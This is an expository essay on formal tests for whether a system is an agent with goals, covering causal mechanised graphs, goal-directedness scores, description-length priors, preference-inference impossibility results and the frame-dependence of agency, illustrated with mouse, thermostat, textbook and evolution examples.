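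For the mouse, the first algorithm starts with six variables and 30 ordered pairs. The results that matter follow from the formula above:

| Experiment | $p$ | $q$ | Cheese if it turns right | Cheese if it turns left | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| Ice usually reverses the turn | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
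| Turn doesn't affect position, cheese usually on the right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Turn doesn't affect position, cheese usually on the left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Position doesn't affect cheese, ordinary ice | 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Position doesn't affect cheese, ice usually reverses the turn | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | tie |

When the experimenter moves the cheese from right to left, the mouse's rule changes from "turn right" to "turn left", so there is an edge from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there are no effects to cut and the edge meets the first condition. To test the second condition, the experimenter sets $p$ to one half, so that the mouse ends up in a random square whichever way it turns. The mouse now has no reason to change its rule when she moves the cheese, so the edge meets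 the second condition too and is terminal.

The ice also affects the mouse's rule. If the ice usually reverses the turn, the mouse does better to turn left and slide right. But if the experimenter first makes the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse lands, changing the ice no longer affects the rule. The edge from the ice to the rule therefore fails the first condition and is not terminal.

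The second algorithm classifies the turn as a decision, getting the cheese as its utility, and the position as a means to getting the cheese. The experiment therefore identifies a goal as well as an agent, although it can find goals only among the variables the experimenter included.

The result is different for a mouse whose legs make it always turn right. Moving the cheese doesn't change its rule, so no edge goes into the rule and the algorithm finds no agent. MEG gave this mouse the highest possible score, and comparing description lengths left the odds even. The causal test needs only one choice between two options, because it doesn't look for a pattern in a long record.

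The test also bears on Shah's warning about new circumstances. A rule that follows the cheese when it moves has passed in some new circumstances, but only those the experimenter tried. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's responses to interventions might distinguish its true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour under one set of conditions. They leave extending MEG in this way to future work.

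### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true graph, with the right decisions and utilities assigned to the right agents, under five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, all linked by the effects of its decisions, and no such link connects two agents.
2. Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, including after any change that the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
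3. When several rules are equally good, the agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that the algorithms find every decision uses a test in which the agent's choice responds to its consequences only while it can affect them. The first assumption guarantees that the decision has some utility downstream. The fifth lets the experimenter make every variable on the way copy the one before, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent chooses 1, since it is optimal. When she reverses the last link, it chooses 0. If she cuts the decision off from its effects, all rules are equally good and the agent sticks to one of them, by the third assumption, so the response disappears. Without that assumption, a mouse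 that broke ties at random could appear to respond to the cheese even when its turns had no effect.

The proof that the algorithms never mislabel anything else as a decision is much shorter, because this follows directly from the fourth assumption, that only agents adapt for the sake of consequences. The theorem assumes this rather than proves it, and shows that experiments can then locate the agents.

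Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the restrictive one and the rest as more benign. The second looks demanding too, since no real mouse is optimal in every situation. They also give weaker conditions under which the algorithms will still find a decision, though they may also report false ones. The model must include the agent's utility or an intermediate variable leading to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that would alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

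The number of experiments is another obstacle. With 20 variables that have two values each, the first algorithm tests 380 ordered pairs, each under $2^{18}$ settings of the other variables. This comes to about 100 million combinations, and when the variables are mechanisms, the experimenter may have to wait for the system to learn again for each one. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist but usually require further assumptions.

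### What a wrong graph hides

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account of the work, explains the motivation for such a procedure. Researchers use causal diagrams of AI training set-ups to work out what a system has an incentive to do. Their conclusions depend on the diagram being accurate, but people had usually drawn it by judgement.

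One of their examples is a common design in reinforcement learning called *actor-critic*. A critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and an actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility is higher the closer this prediction is to the actual reward.

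An actor-critic system is designed to get more reward, but an analysis of incentives can wrongly conclude that it isn't trying to influence the reward or the state of the world. This happens when the graph shows the critic as the only agent and treats the actor as a mechanical part, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows advice. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward is on the path from the critic's prediction to its utility. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this case to question whether such analyses are reliable.

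An example with invented numbers shows how the causal test finds the missing agent. Suppose action 1 brings a reward of 5 and action 2 a reward of 2. The critic predicts these values, and the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter lowers the reward for action 1 to 1, the critic learns to predict 1 and 2, and the actor switches to action 2. If she makes the same change but holds the critic's predictions at 5 and 2, the actor keeps choosing action 1. The reward therefore affects the actor's choice only through the critic's predictions.

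The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the actor is an agent or a mechanical part. If the experimenter changes how the advice counts towards the actor's utility, for instance by making low predictions worth more than high ones, the actor's rule changes too. The rule stops responding to such changes when the actor's actions have no effects. The edge is terminal, so the actor is an agent with its own utility, and the correct graph has two agents. Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent, which does have an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

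In 2021, Everitt and other researchers also gave the example of a system that recommends content to a user. They proposed that designers reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, to keep it from pushing people towards extreme views. In the graph for this design, the user's later opinions have no effect on the predicted clicks, so the researchers concluded that the system had no incentive to change them.

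Whether this is right depends on where the model came from. If its builders fitted it to past clicks, the data reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. A change in how people's opinions respond to content would then change the model's predictions, and so what the system recommends. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism of the user's later opinions to the system's policy, which the ordinary graph cannot show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis based on an ordinary graph is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

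### Merged agents and missing agents

The algorithms can fail when the first assumption doesn't hold, for example by treating two agents as one. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share a utility. The human knows what she wants, and the robot has to work it out from what she does. According to Kenton and colleagues, the first algorithm draws the mechanised graph correctly, but the second assigns all the decisions to a single agent because they connect to the same utility. It would also treat a tutor and a pupil as one agent if both cared only about the pupil's mark in June. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers about its earlier decisions might separate them, but they have not worked this out.

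The other failure concerns an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through somebody else's policy. In an invented example with the same structure as the paper's, a farmer chooses each morning where to put the cheese, and cares only about keeping the mouse away from her pantry on the left. The mouse turns before it can see the cheese, so where she puts it today doesn't affect which way the mouse turns today. Her habit does affect the mouse, because a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right learns to turn right.

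The farmer has a goal, and she would put the cheese somewhere else if the pantry were on the other side. The algorithm fails to identify her as an agent because it tests each pair of mechanisms with all the others held fixed. When the mouse's rule is fixed, nothing she does with the cheese can protect the pantry, so moving the pantry gives her no reason to change her rule. The algorithm labels the cheese's position and the pantry's safety as chance, and the mouse as the only agent.

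This failure matters for reward schedules because people often set them up to shape a learner's habits, and a reward that arrives after the learner has acted cannot affect that action. The remedy is to let the learner adapt while testing whoever sets the schedule, but the published algorithm does not do this. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to generalise the algorithm and which agents learn to influence others through their policies in this way.

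### Use on real systems

*Discovering Agents* contains definitions, proofs and worked models. Kenton and colleagues derived the graphs for the mouse, the actor-critic system and the recommender by reasoning about what would happen, without running the algorithms on data from any real or simulated system. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, describe the procedure as theoretical and not usable in practice.

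Tom Everitt, one of those two, defended this in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, under zac_kenton's post about the paper. He sees the work's value as mainly conceptual and considers it "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist. This defence is fair, because an experimenter can use the definition to decide what to look for, and can move the cheese by hand, even if nobody has automated the search.

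Several later papers use related methods to address theoretical questions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the graphs to distinguish theories of rational choice. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that varies the mixture of two interventions to find the point at which an agent's best decision switches. For the mouse on ordinary ice, the decision switches when the cheese is on the right exactly half the time.

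The coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues may be the closest thing to a test on a real learning system, but they moved the coin after training had ended, so the training process had no chance to adapt to the change. To apply the causal test to that process, they would have had to move the coin during training and see whether training produced a different policy.

### Who decides what is a mechanism

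The algorithms need each variable to be labelled in advance as object-level or mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't say how to do this. The same mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the two drawings represent essentially the same causal model. The algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing with mechanism variables, because the other has no mechanisms for it to connect. MEG gives both drawings the same score.

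The problem also arises in realistic cases. Suppose a person takes the mouse's place, and a notice on the wall says which side the cheese is usually on. She reads it and turns accordingly. If we treat the notice as information about how the world works, changing it changes a mechanism, her decision rule changes in response, and she may be an agent. If we treat it as something she sees that morning, her rule is "read the notice and go where it says". This rule stays the same whatever the notice says, so there is no longer an edge between the mechanisms.

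Kenton and colleagues offer some guidance. They require a clear procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including every mechanism. They also use repetition to distinguish object-level variables, which take a new value in each episode, from mechanisms, which describe what holds across many episodes. On this account, the notice is object-level if it changes every morning and describes that morning's cheese, but it gives information about a mechanism if it stays up for months.

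This is a much better answer than leaving the labels to taste. It does require someone to say how long an episode is.

### The same learner on two time scales

Whether a learning system counts as an agent can depend on the length of an episode. The following case uses the numbers from the mouse on ice, though none of these papers works through it. Suppose a mouse turns the same way as yesterday if it got the cheese then, and the other way if it didn't.

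In the original set-up, turning right succeeds 70% of the time and turning left fails 70% of the time, so the mouse turns right today with probability 0.7, whichever way it turned yesterday. When the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, that probability falls to 0.3. If she makes the mouse's position independent of its turn, either turn succeeds half the time, and the mouse turns right on half the mornings wherever the cheese is.

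A second mouse sees where the cheese was each morning, even if it didn't get any, and goes to that side the next day. The two mice respond as follows:

| Share of mornings on which the mouse turns right | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse, turns matter | 70% | 30% |
| First mouse, turns have no effect | 50% | 50% |
| Second mouse, turns matter | 90% | 10% |
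| Second mouse, turns have no effect | 90% | 10% |

Both mice adapt when the cheese moves. The first mouse stops adapting when its turns no longer have any effect, so its edge is terminal and the algorithm classifies it as an agent that wants cheese. The second mouse keeps following the cheese even then, so the algorithm does not classify it as an agent. But when turns do have an effect, the second mouse gets the cheese more often, on 66% of mornings, compared with 58% for the first mouse and 70% for an optimal one.

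The first mouse passes the causal test with a rule that fits in one sentence. Describing it as a device is about as short as describing it in terms of a goal, so comparing the lengths would give little support for calling it an agent. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement between the two tests, because the mouse isn't optimal and so doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

These results treat each morning as an episode. If the observer instead treats a whole year as one episode, the object-level variables are 365 turns and 365 results, and the mouse's policy is the rule that gives each turn from the history so far. That rule, "repeat what worked, otherwise switch", is the same whether the cheese is usually on the right or the left. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's turns but not its policy, so no edge runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule, and the algorithm finds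 no agent.

The same mouse follows a fixed rule over a year and adapts its behaviour to its consequences from one morning to the next. Orseau and colleagues define a policy over whole histories. Under this definition, a learning system never changes its policy by learning, and only something outside the system, such as its designer or natural selection, could change it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count thermostats and trained policies as agents only together with the processes that created them.

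An appendix to their paper shows how to get from one time scale to the other. In its example, a program chooses between options and receives a reward in each of two rounds, and its second choice depends on its first choice and reward. They then leave out the first choice and reward, so the influence that passed through them becomes a direct edge from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's decision rule. Finally, they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. The resulting graph has a terminal edge, which started out as an ordinary effect of past events on the next choice.

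The result depends on the mouse as well as on the observer's choice of episode. The second mouse fails on both time scales, and so does a mouse that always turns right. For the first mouse, each result is correct for the episode chosen, so a claim that it "adapts its policy" is incomplete unless it specifies the period.

Language models raise the same question. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no new experiments, adopts the causal definition but treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how a system adapts. A language model adjusts its replies to the conversation while its parameters stay fixed, some robotic grippers update their parameters after a failed grasp, and people can also revise how they learn. A language model has a fixed policy if an observer treats the whole conversation as one episode, but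 its policy can change between replies if she treats each reply as an episode and the earlier messages as past experience.

The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait. Suppose a third mouse goes to whichever side has had the cheese on more mornings so far. After 1,000 mornings with the cheese on the right 90% of the time, the tally is about 900 to 100. If she then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the gap shrinks by an average of 0.8 a morning, so the mouse takes about another 1,000 mornings to change sides. If she stops after a month, she will wrongly conclude that the mouse's rule does not respond to the cheese.

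## How the verdict depends on the observer's language, assumptions and variables

Watching a process for longer can correct a verdict reached too early. But two careful observers can still disagree about whether it is an agent after watching everything it does, because they describe it in different languages, make different assumptions about how it reasons, or record different variables. Sometimes each verdict is correct given the observer's stated choice of language, assumptions or variables, but in other cases nothing except that choice supports the verdict.

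### A planner among the devices

For the mouse that always found the cheese at ten different junctions, the odds favoured an agent by about 257 million to one. They returned to even once the observer allowed devices the rule "turn towards the cheese". If she allows the rule but gives it a prior weight of 1/1,024, as if it took ten bits to state, the odds favour an agent by just under 1,024 to one. Watching the mouse for longer hardly changes these odds, because the agent account and this one device predict every turn equally well.

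A universal prior, which gives every program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, has the same effect. Some of these programs are planners, which take a goal and work out the best outputs. Orseau and colleagues note that the prior therefore contains an "interpreter" for all agents, and that the interpreter's length limits the extra bits needed to describe an agent as a device. They state this only in words, but the limit on the odds follows from their definitions.

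Let the planner take $c$ bits, including the observer's map of the environment and her allowance for errors. The planner followed by a goal $u$ of $\ell(u)$ bits is a device of $c + \ell(u)$ bits, and it gives the outputs the same probability $\pi_u$ as the agent account does. The device mixture includes all these devices, so

$$M_d \;\ge\; \sum_u 2^{-(c+\ell(u))}\,\pi_u \;=\; 2^{-c} M_g, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{M_g}{M_d} \le 2^{c}.$$

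If agents and devices start with equal prior weight, the odds in favor of an agent cannot exceed $2^c$, however long the observation lasts. With $c = 10$, the probability that the process is an agent stays below 99.91%. With $c = 1{,}000$, the limit on the odds has 302 digits and makes no practical difference.

Conversely, any deterministic device can be described as an agent. Given the device's rule $d$, define a utility function that is 1 when the latest output is what $d$ would have given, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this *trivial utility function* copies $d$ forever. Stating its goal takes the bits for $d$ plus $k$ bits for "reward agreement with the following rule". If the staircase takes 12 bits and $k$ is 8, the goal of behaving like it takes 20 bits. If the observer also averages over unknown error rates, she needs up to $\log_2(T+1)$ more bits to encode a perfect record of $T$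 rounds.

For deterministic rules and agents that make no errors, the trivial utility function limits the device account's advantage to at most $k$ bits, so the odds stay between $2^{-k}$ and $2^c$.

A longer record normally reduces the influence of the prior, but it doesn't here because both mixtures end up making nearly the same predictions. Further outputs then give the observer little evidence for favoring one mixture over the other.

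### Changing the language

The numbers $c$ and $k$ depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, $c$ might be 3, and a record could favour an agent by at most eight to one. In a more basic language, the same record might favour an agent by hundreds of bits.

Two observers who use different languages can calculate how much their results could differ. If a program of at most $t$ bits translates each language into the other, switching languages changes the length of each account by at most $t$ bits, and the difference between the two lengths by at most $2t$. With a 20-bit translator, an account that is 50 bits shorter in one language is still at least 10 bits shorter in the other, but one that is only 30 bits shorter might become the longer one. The choice of language can therefore change the verdict only when the lengths differ by no more than $2t$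 bits, and the verdict is arbitrary only if an observer may invent a language to suit the case.

### Charging for computing time

The limit of $2^c$ is low whenever the planner's program is short, even if the program would run for centuries. The *speed prior* also penalizes devices for computing time. In a simple version, each doubling of the time adds one bit to the penalty. A planner that looks ten moves ahead, with four possible moves each time, compares about a million sequences, which adds 20 bits. Looking twenty moves ahead adds 40 bits. The limit on the odds then rises with the difficulty of the planning, so a process that plans well can look much more like an agent.

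The charge also creates the opposite problem, since agents still plan for free and a slow device can avoid the charge by being restated as a goal. Some invented figures show how the remedy that Orseau and colleagues suggest, counting the length of the goal twice, helps:

| Process | Device account | Goal counted once | Goal counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule: 100 bits, plus 30 for computing time | 130 | 108 | 216 |
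| Planning for a short goal: 200 bits for the planner, 15 for the goal, 40 for computing time | 255 | 15 | 30 |

In the first row, the goal is the trivial utility function with $k = 8$. Counting this goal once makes the slow rule look like an agent by 22 bits, while counting it twice makes the rule a device by 86 bits. In the second row, counting the short goal twice reduces a very large lead by only 15 bits. The correction works because disguising a rule as a goal adds the rule's whole length to the goal.

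Orseau and colleagues also mention priors that depend on what the observer knows and how much she can compute. Two people using such priors can reach different answers about the same Go program, but each learns which description is easier for her to use.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

So far, a planner has meant a program that finds the best outputs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word more broadly, for any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so a planner can be forgetful, biased or perverse. They imagine an observer who knows the environment and the complete policy $\pi$, including what the system would do in situations it never meets. She has to split $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

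Their first theorem is that every reward function is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Consider the mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| Planner | Reward function | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner: does whatever brings most reward | cheese is good | goes to the cheese |
| Anti-planner: does whatever brings least reward | cheese is bad | goes to the cheese |
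| Rule-follower: goes to the cheese whatever the rewards | nothing matters | goes to the cheese |

Moving the cheese cannot distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same response to every move. The choice between them makes no difference to predicting the mouse, but it matters to someone who wants to help it. She should put out more cheese if the first account is true and take it away if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy she adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

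One might hope to choose the simplest account, but the main result of the paper is that simplicity does not help. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program, as in Kosoy's measure. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. And anyone who has the policy can build the rule-follower in a few more bits, by returning that policy and setting all rewards to zero. Together these give

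$$K(\text{rule-follower}, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + a \;\le\; K(p, R) + b$$

for every pair that fits, where $a$ and $b$ are small constants. The rule-follower is therefore always among the shortest accounts. So is a planner that looks only at immediate reward, combined with the trivial utility function.

The anti-planner needs a separate argument. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged, because the two signs cancel. This adds only a few bits to the account, so an observer who prefers short accounts still cannot tell whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it.

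The constants are small only if the language can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could invent a language in which the right pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is very long. They call a language reasonable if the constants are low enough, but acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

They also conjecture that, for people, the account we would accept is longer than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An acceptable account of a person has to specify how strong such a bias is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the account has to specify that too. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and it is weaker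 for processes with few biases. The account "plans perfectly, likes cheese" can be about as short as the rule-follower account, but it is still not clearly shorter than its own mirror image.

Penalizing computing time does not help, because the rule-follower never uses its reward function and runs as fast as the policy does. This is consistent with what Orseau and colleagues found, since their agents plan without penalty, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann penalize every planner for its own computation. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude these pairs, but a planner could then follow a rule in half the situations and use a trivial utility function in the rest.

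### Adding assumptions or evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The formal criteria make such assumptions too. Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent chooses optimally. An anti-planner that hates cheese, meaning a mouse that always chooses the worst action by its own preferences, would also change its turn when the cheese moved and stop responding when its turns had no effect. The experiments would produce the same graph, so the observer can conclude that the mouse wants more cheese only by assuming optimality. Orseau and colleagues allow every error rate, and MEG allows every level of success, so with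 two options neither method distinguishes a mouse that likes cheese from one that hates it and always errs.

A less demanding assumption is that people are nearly rational, with errors that a flexible model can learn. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt of this kind promising. Another approach treats biases as the best use of limited thinking capacity in the environment where people evolved. They doubt that this is feasible, and object that it assumes people want what evolution selected for.

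Looking inside a system can also help identify its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. In their example, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one pair of cards would give Bob the better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will because he seems so confident. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

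This reply is persuasive for a program whose code is clear, but the observer must still know that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and the variables in a human brain don't even have names.

The choice of goal is therefore arbitrary if the observer has only the behaviour and a preference for short explanations. Once she adds an assumption about rationality, the choice depends on that assumption, and she should be no more confident in the goal than in the assumption.

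### What the observer writes down

In a causal model, even the label "decision" depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. A workshop builds it, and its readings are correct or not. Three people model the same events:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
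| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. The second model leaves out the blueprint, so the thermometer is labelled as the decision instead. The third leaves out correctness, so getting the right thermometer becomes the goal. In general, when a model omits a decision, the decision label moves to the variables that the decision directly affects. When a model omits a utility, the utility label moves to the variables that directly affect that utility.

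The first two models label the thermometer differently because its mechanism means something different in each. In the first, the mechanism is how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, while in the second it is what kind of thermometer gets made, which includes the designer's influence. All three models are correct, so the labels depend on which variables are included.

The example also shows why an observer cannot be sure that a goal is final. Adding correctness to the third model shows that the thermometer was only a means, and adding a patient's health might show the same about correctness. New variables can reveal that a supposed goal serves another one, but no finite list of variables rules out a further goal.

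Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that represent something the modeller cares about. Each variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

The MEG score changes with the observer's list too. When she doesn't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues have her choose *target variables* and then take the highest score for any utility function of those variables. Take the mouse that sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability. Their definitions give the following scores for two different mice:

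| Target variables | Always goes to the cheese | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which way it turns | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which way it turns and where the cheese is | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first mouse scores zero when the observer considers only its turns, because it goes left and right equally often and a fixed preference for one side predicts its turns no better than guessing. If the observer also includes the position of the cheese, both mice get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

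This is the trivial utility function again. They suggest either penalising complicated utility functions or leaving the system's own actions out of the target. Leaving out the actions helps less if another variable records them. On a grid without ice, the mouse's final square shows which way it turned, so the mouse that always turns right also scores 0.69 for its final square.

The score also depends on how finely the observer describes the options. If the first mouse always runs, and the observer distinguishes running from walking, the mouse has four options instead of two. Its score for getting the cheese stays at 0.69, but its score for getting the cheese at a run is 1.39. Both scores are correct, but they are for different goals. A low score may mean only that the observer left out the variable that the process optimizes.

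### Is all agency relative?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues extend this kind of relativity to agency in general. They start from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of choices an observer uses to decide whether a system meets each requirement. They argue that every requirement depends on such a choice, so agency does too.

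Abel and his co-authors illustrate their premise about boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person can use a stick to act or to feel the way, and we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can count a learning program's random-number generator as part of the program or not, and the best policy can differ depending on where we draw the boundary. They anticipate the objection that moving the boundary only changes which system we are discussing, and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

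Kenton and colleagues' premise about the source of action is that one plausible set of causal variables sometimes reveals an agent when another does not. The thermometer example doesn't show this, since all three models contain an agent. A clearer case is a model of the mouse that includes its turn but nothing the turn affects, because the causal test cannot find a decision there. But this observer has left out the effects that the test needs, so her result is weak evidence that there is no agent.

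The third premise is that any system with outputs can be described as having some goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits all behaviour, so an observer needs a further principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. They call the choice of that principle arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, among other results, provides good support for the need for a principle, but arbitrariness is a stronger claim. Comparing description lengths also requires choosing a language, but a description that is shorter by a large enough margin stays shorter in any similar language.

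They argue that a policy which maps each input to an output can count as adaptive, because its outputs change with its inputs, or as fixed, because the mapping stays the same. The mouse that repeats whatever worked yesterday is an example, since it passed the causal test when an episode was a day and failed when an episode was a year.

Even if all four premises hold for many systems, the verdict need not vary for every system. A thermostat stuck at 20° gives the same output whatever its input. Observers may disagree about whether it has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, but because its output never changes, it isn't adaptive under any choice of which changes count. It therefore fails the definition in every frame that draws the same boundary, though each verdict can still be called relative to a frame.

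The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics, where an observer on a train can convert her measurements into those of someone on the platform. Some of the choices in this section allow a similar conversion. The length of a translator between two languages limits how much the odds can differ between them, and removing the blueprint from the first thermometer model produces the second. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a philosophical argument and gives no general rule for converting between frames. It leaves a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

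It also leaves open how to choose a frame, but suggests that Dennett's idea of usefulness could be made into a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If so, the choice is not arbitrary once the observer has a purpose. Someone predicting where a walker will go next can treat the stick as part of the walker, but someone designing a better stick has to treat them separately.

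## Fixed curricula and reward schedules, and the goals of their authors

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room gets cold, which now makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the causal test. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore passes if the observer includes its *creation process*, the design, training or selection that produced it and might have produced a different one.

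The same reasoning applies to a program that has finished learning. Its policy is frozen, but training in a changed world would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

### A book and the person who wrote it

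We can apply Kenton and colleagues' reasoning to an exercise book that teaches carrying before borrowing, though they don't discuss teaching materials. Suppose that with a new teaching method, pupils learn more if borrowing comes first. The printed book doesn't change. If its author had known about this when she wrote it, she would have put borrowing first, but she would have had no reason to do so if the order didn't affect what pupils learn. The book therefore passes the causal test only when it is considered together with its author. The same is true of a fixed reward rule, such as a note inside the cover promising a point for every right answer.

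This also suggests looking at the history of the sheet of paper that lists the teacher's choices, since we can't tell it from the teacher by its outputs. The history shows that somebody worked out the answers for a purpose and would have worked out different ones if pupils learned differently.

The history may also show that the purpose wasn't teaching. Suppose three identical books have different origins. An author chose the order of one to help pupils learn, a publisher chose the order of another to save paper, and a copyist took the order of the third from an older book. The books would have differed in different circumstances:

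| What changes beforehand | Author | Publisher | Copyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn more if borrowing comes first | new order | no change | no change |
| Paper doubles in price | no change | fewer pages | no change |
| The older book has another order | no change | no change | new order |

The copyist's book depends on the older book as a weathervane's direction depends on the wind. It would do so even if nobody ever used the copy, so this dependence fails the second condition for a terminal edge. To find a purpose in the order of the copy's pages, we would have to include the older book's writer in the process.

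This test applies to almost anything with a maker. If a plumber wedged a rock into a pipe to block it, he would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass. An identical rock that a flood washed into the pipe fails, because no one chose it to block the pipe. The difference matters for predicting what will happen if the pipe is replaced, though not for predicting what either rock will do next. Likewise, an author's goal is little help in guessing what is on page 12 once the book is open, but it is useful for guessing what she will change in the next edition.

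The evidence about an author is usually weaker than the evidence about the mouse. An experimenter can move the cheese and see what the mouse does, but she can't rerun the writing of a published book. She can compare editions, read drafts or ask the author. Even an author who cares a lot about pupils will leave the book unchanged if she never finds out how they do.

### Selection without foresight

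Some creation processes don't involve a person with a plan. Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that in popular accounts of evolution, "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, examined this way of talking in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He distinguishes treating the products of natural selection as agents from treating selection itself as one.

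One of Okasha's examples of a product of selection is a cactus, which biologists can treat as if it had the goal of surviving and grew spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that describing organisms as agents is often justified, but that describing selection as an agent often goes too far and causes confusion.

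The causal test seems less cautious when applied to the cactus. If spines began to attract hungry animals, cacti with fewer spines would leave more offspring, and over many generations the spines would dwindle. A change in the animals' tastes would not have this effect if spines made no difference to survival or reproduction. The cactus together with its evolutionary history therefore passes the test for much the same reason as the thermostat together with its designers.

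Natural selection can't prepare for future conditions, because it acts on variants that already exist, through differences in how many offspring they leave. It also needn't lead to the best overall result. Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, so biologists need evidence from each case before they call a trait an adaptation.

Selection can lower the average number of offspring in a population, as an invented example shows. When two animals that share food meet, each has three offspring, and when two fighters meet, each has one. When a fighter meets a sharer, the fighter has five and the sharer has none. A rare fighter among sharers has five offspring while the others have three, so fighters spread until the whole population fights and each animal has one. An observer who thought that selection was trying to raise the average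 would have predicted the opposite.

Selection could also produce a good curriculum. Suppose a hundred publishers each print the same exercises in a random order, and every year schools buy whichever book last year's pupils did best with. After a few decades the surviving book may suit pupils very well, although none of the publishers thought about the order. This book and the process that selected it pass the causal test. An observer who sees only the book can't tell it from one that a thoughtful author wrote.

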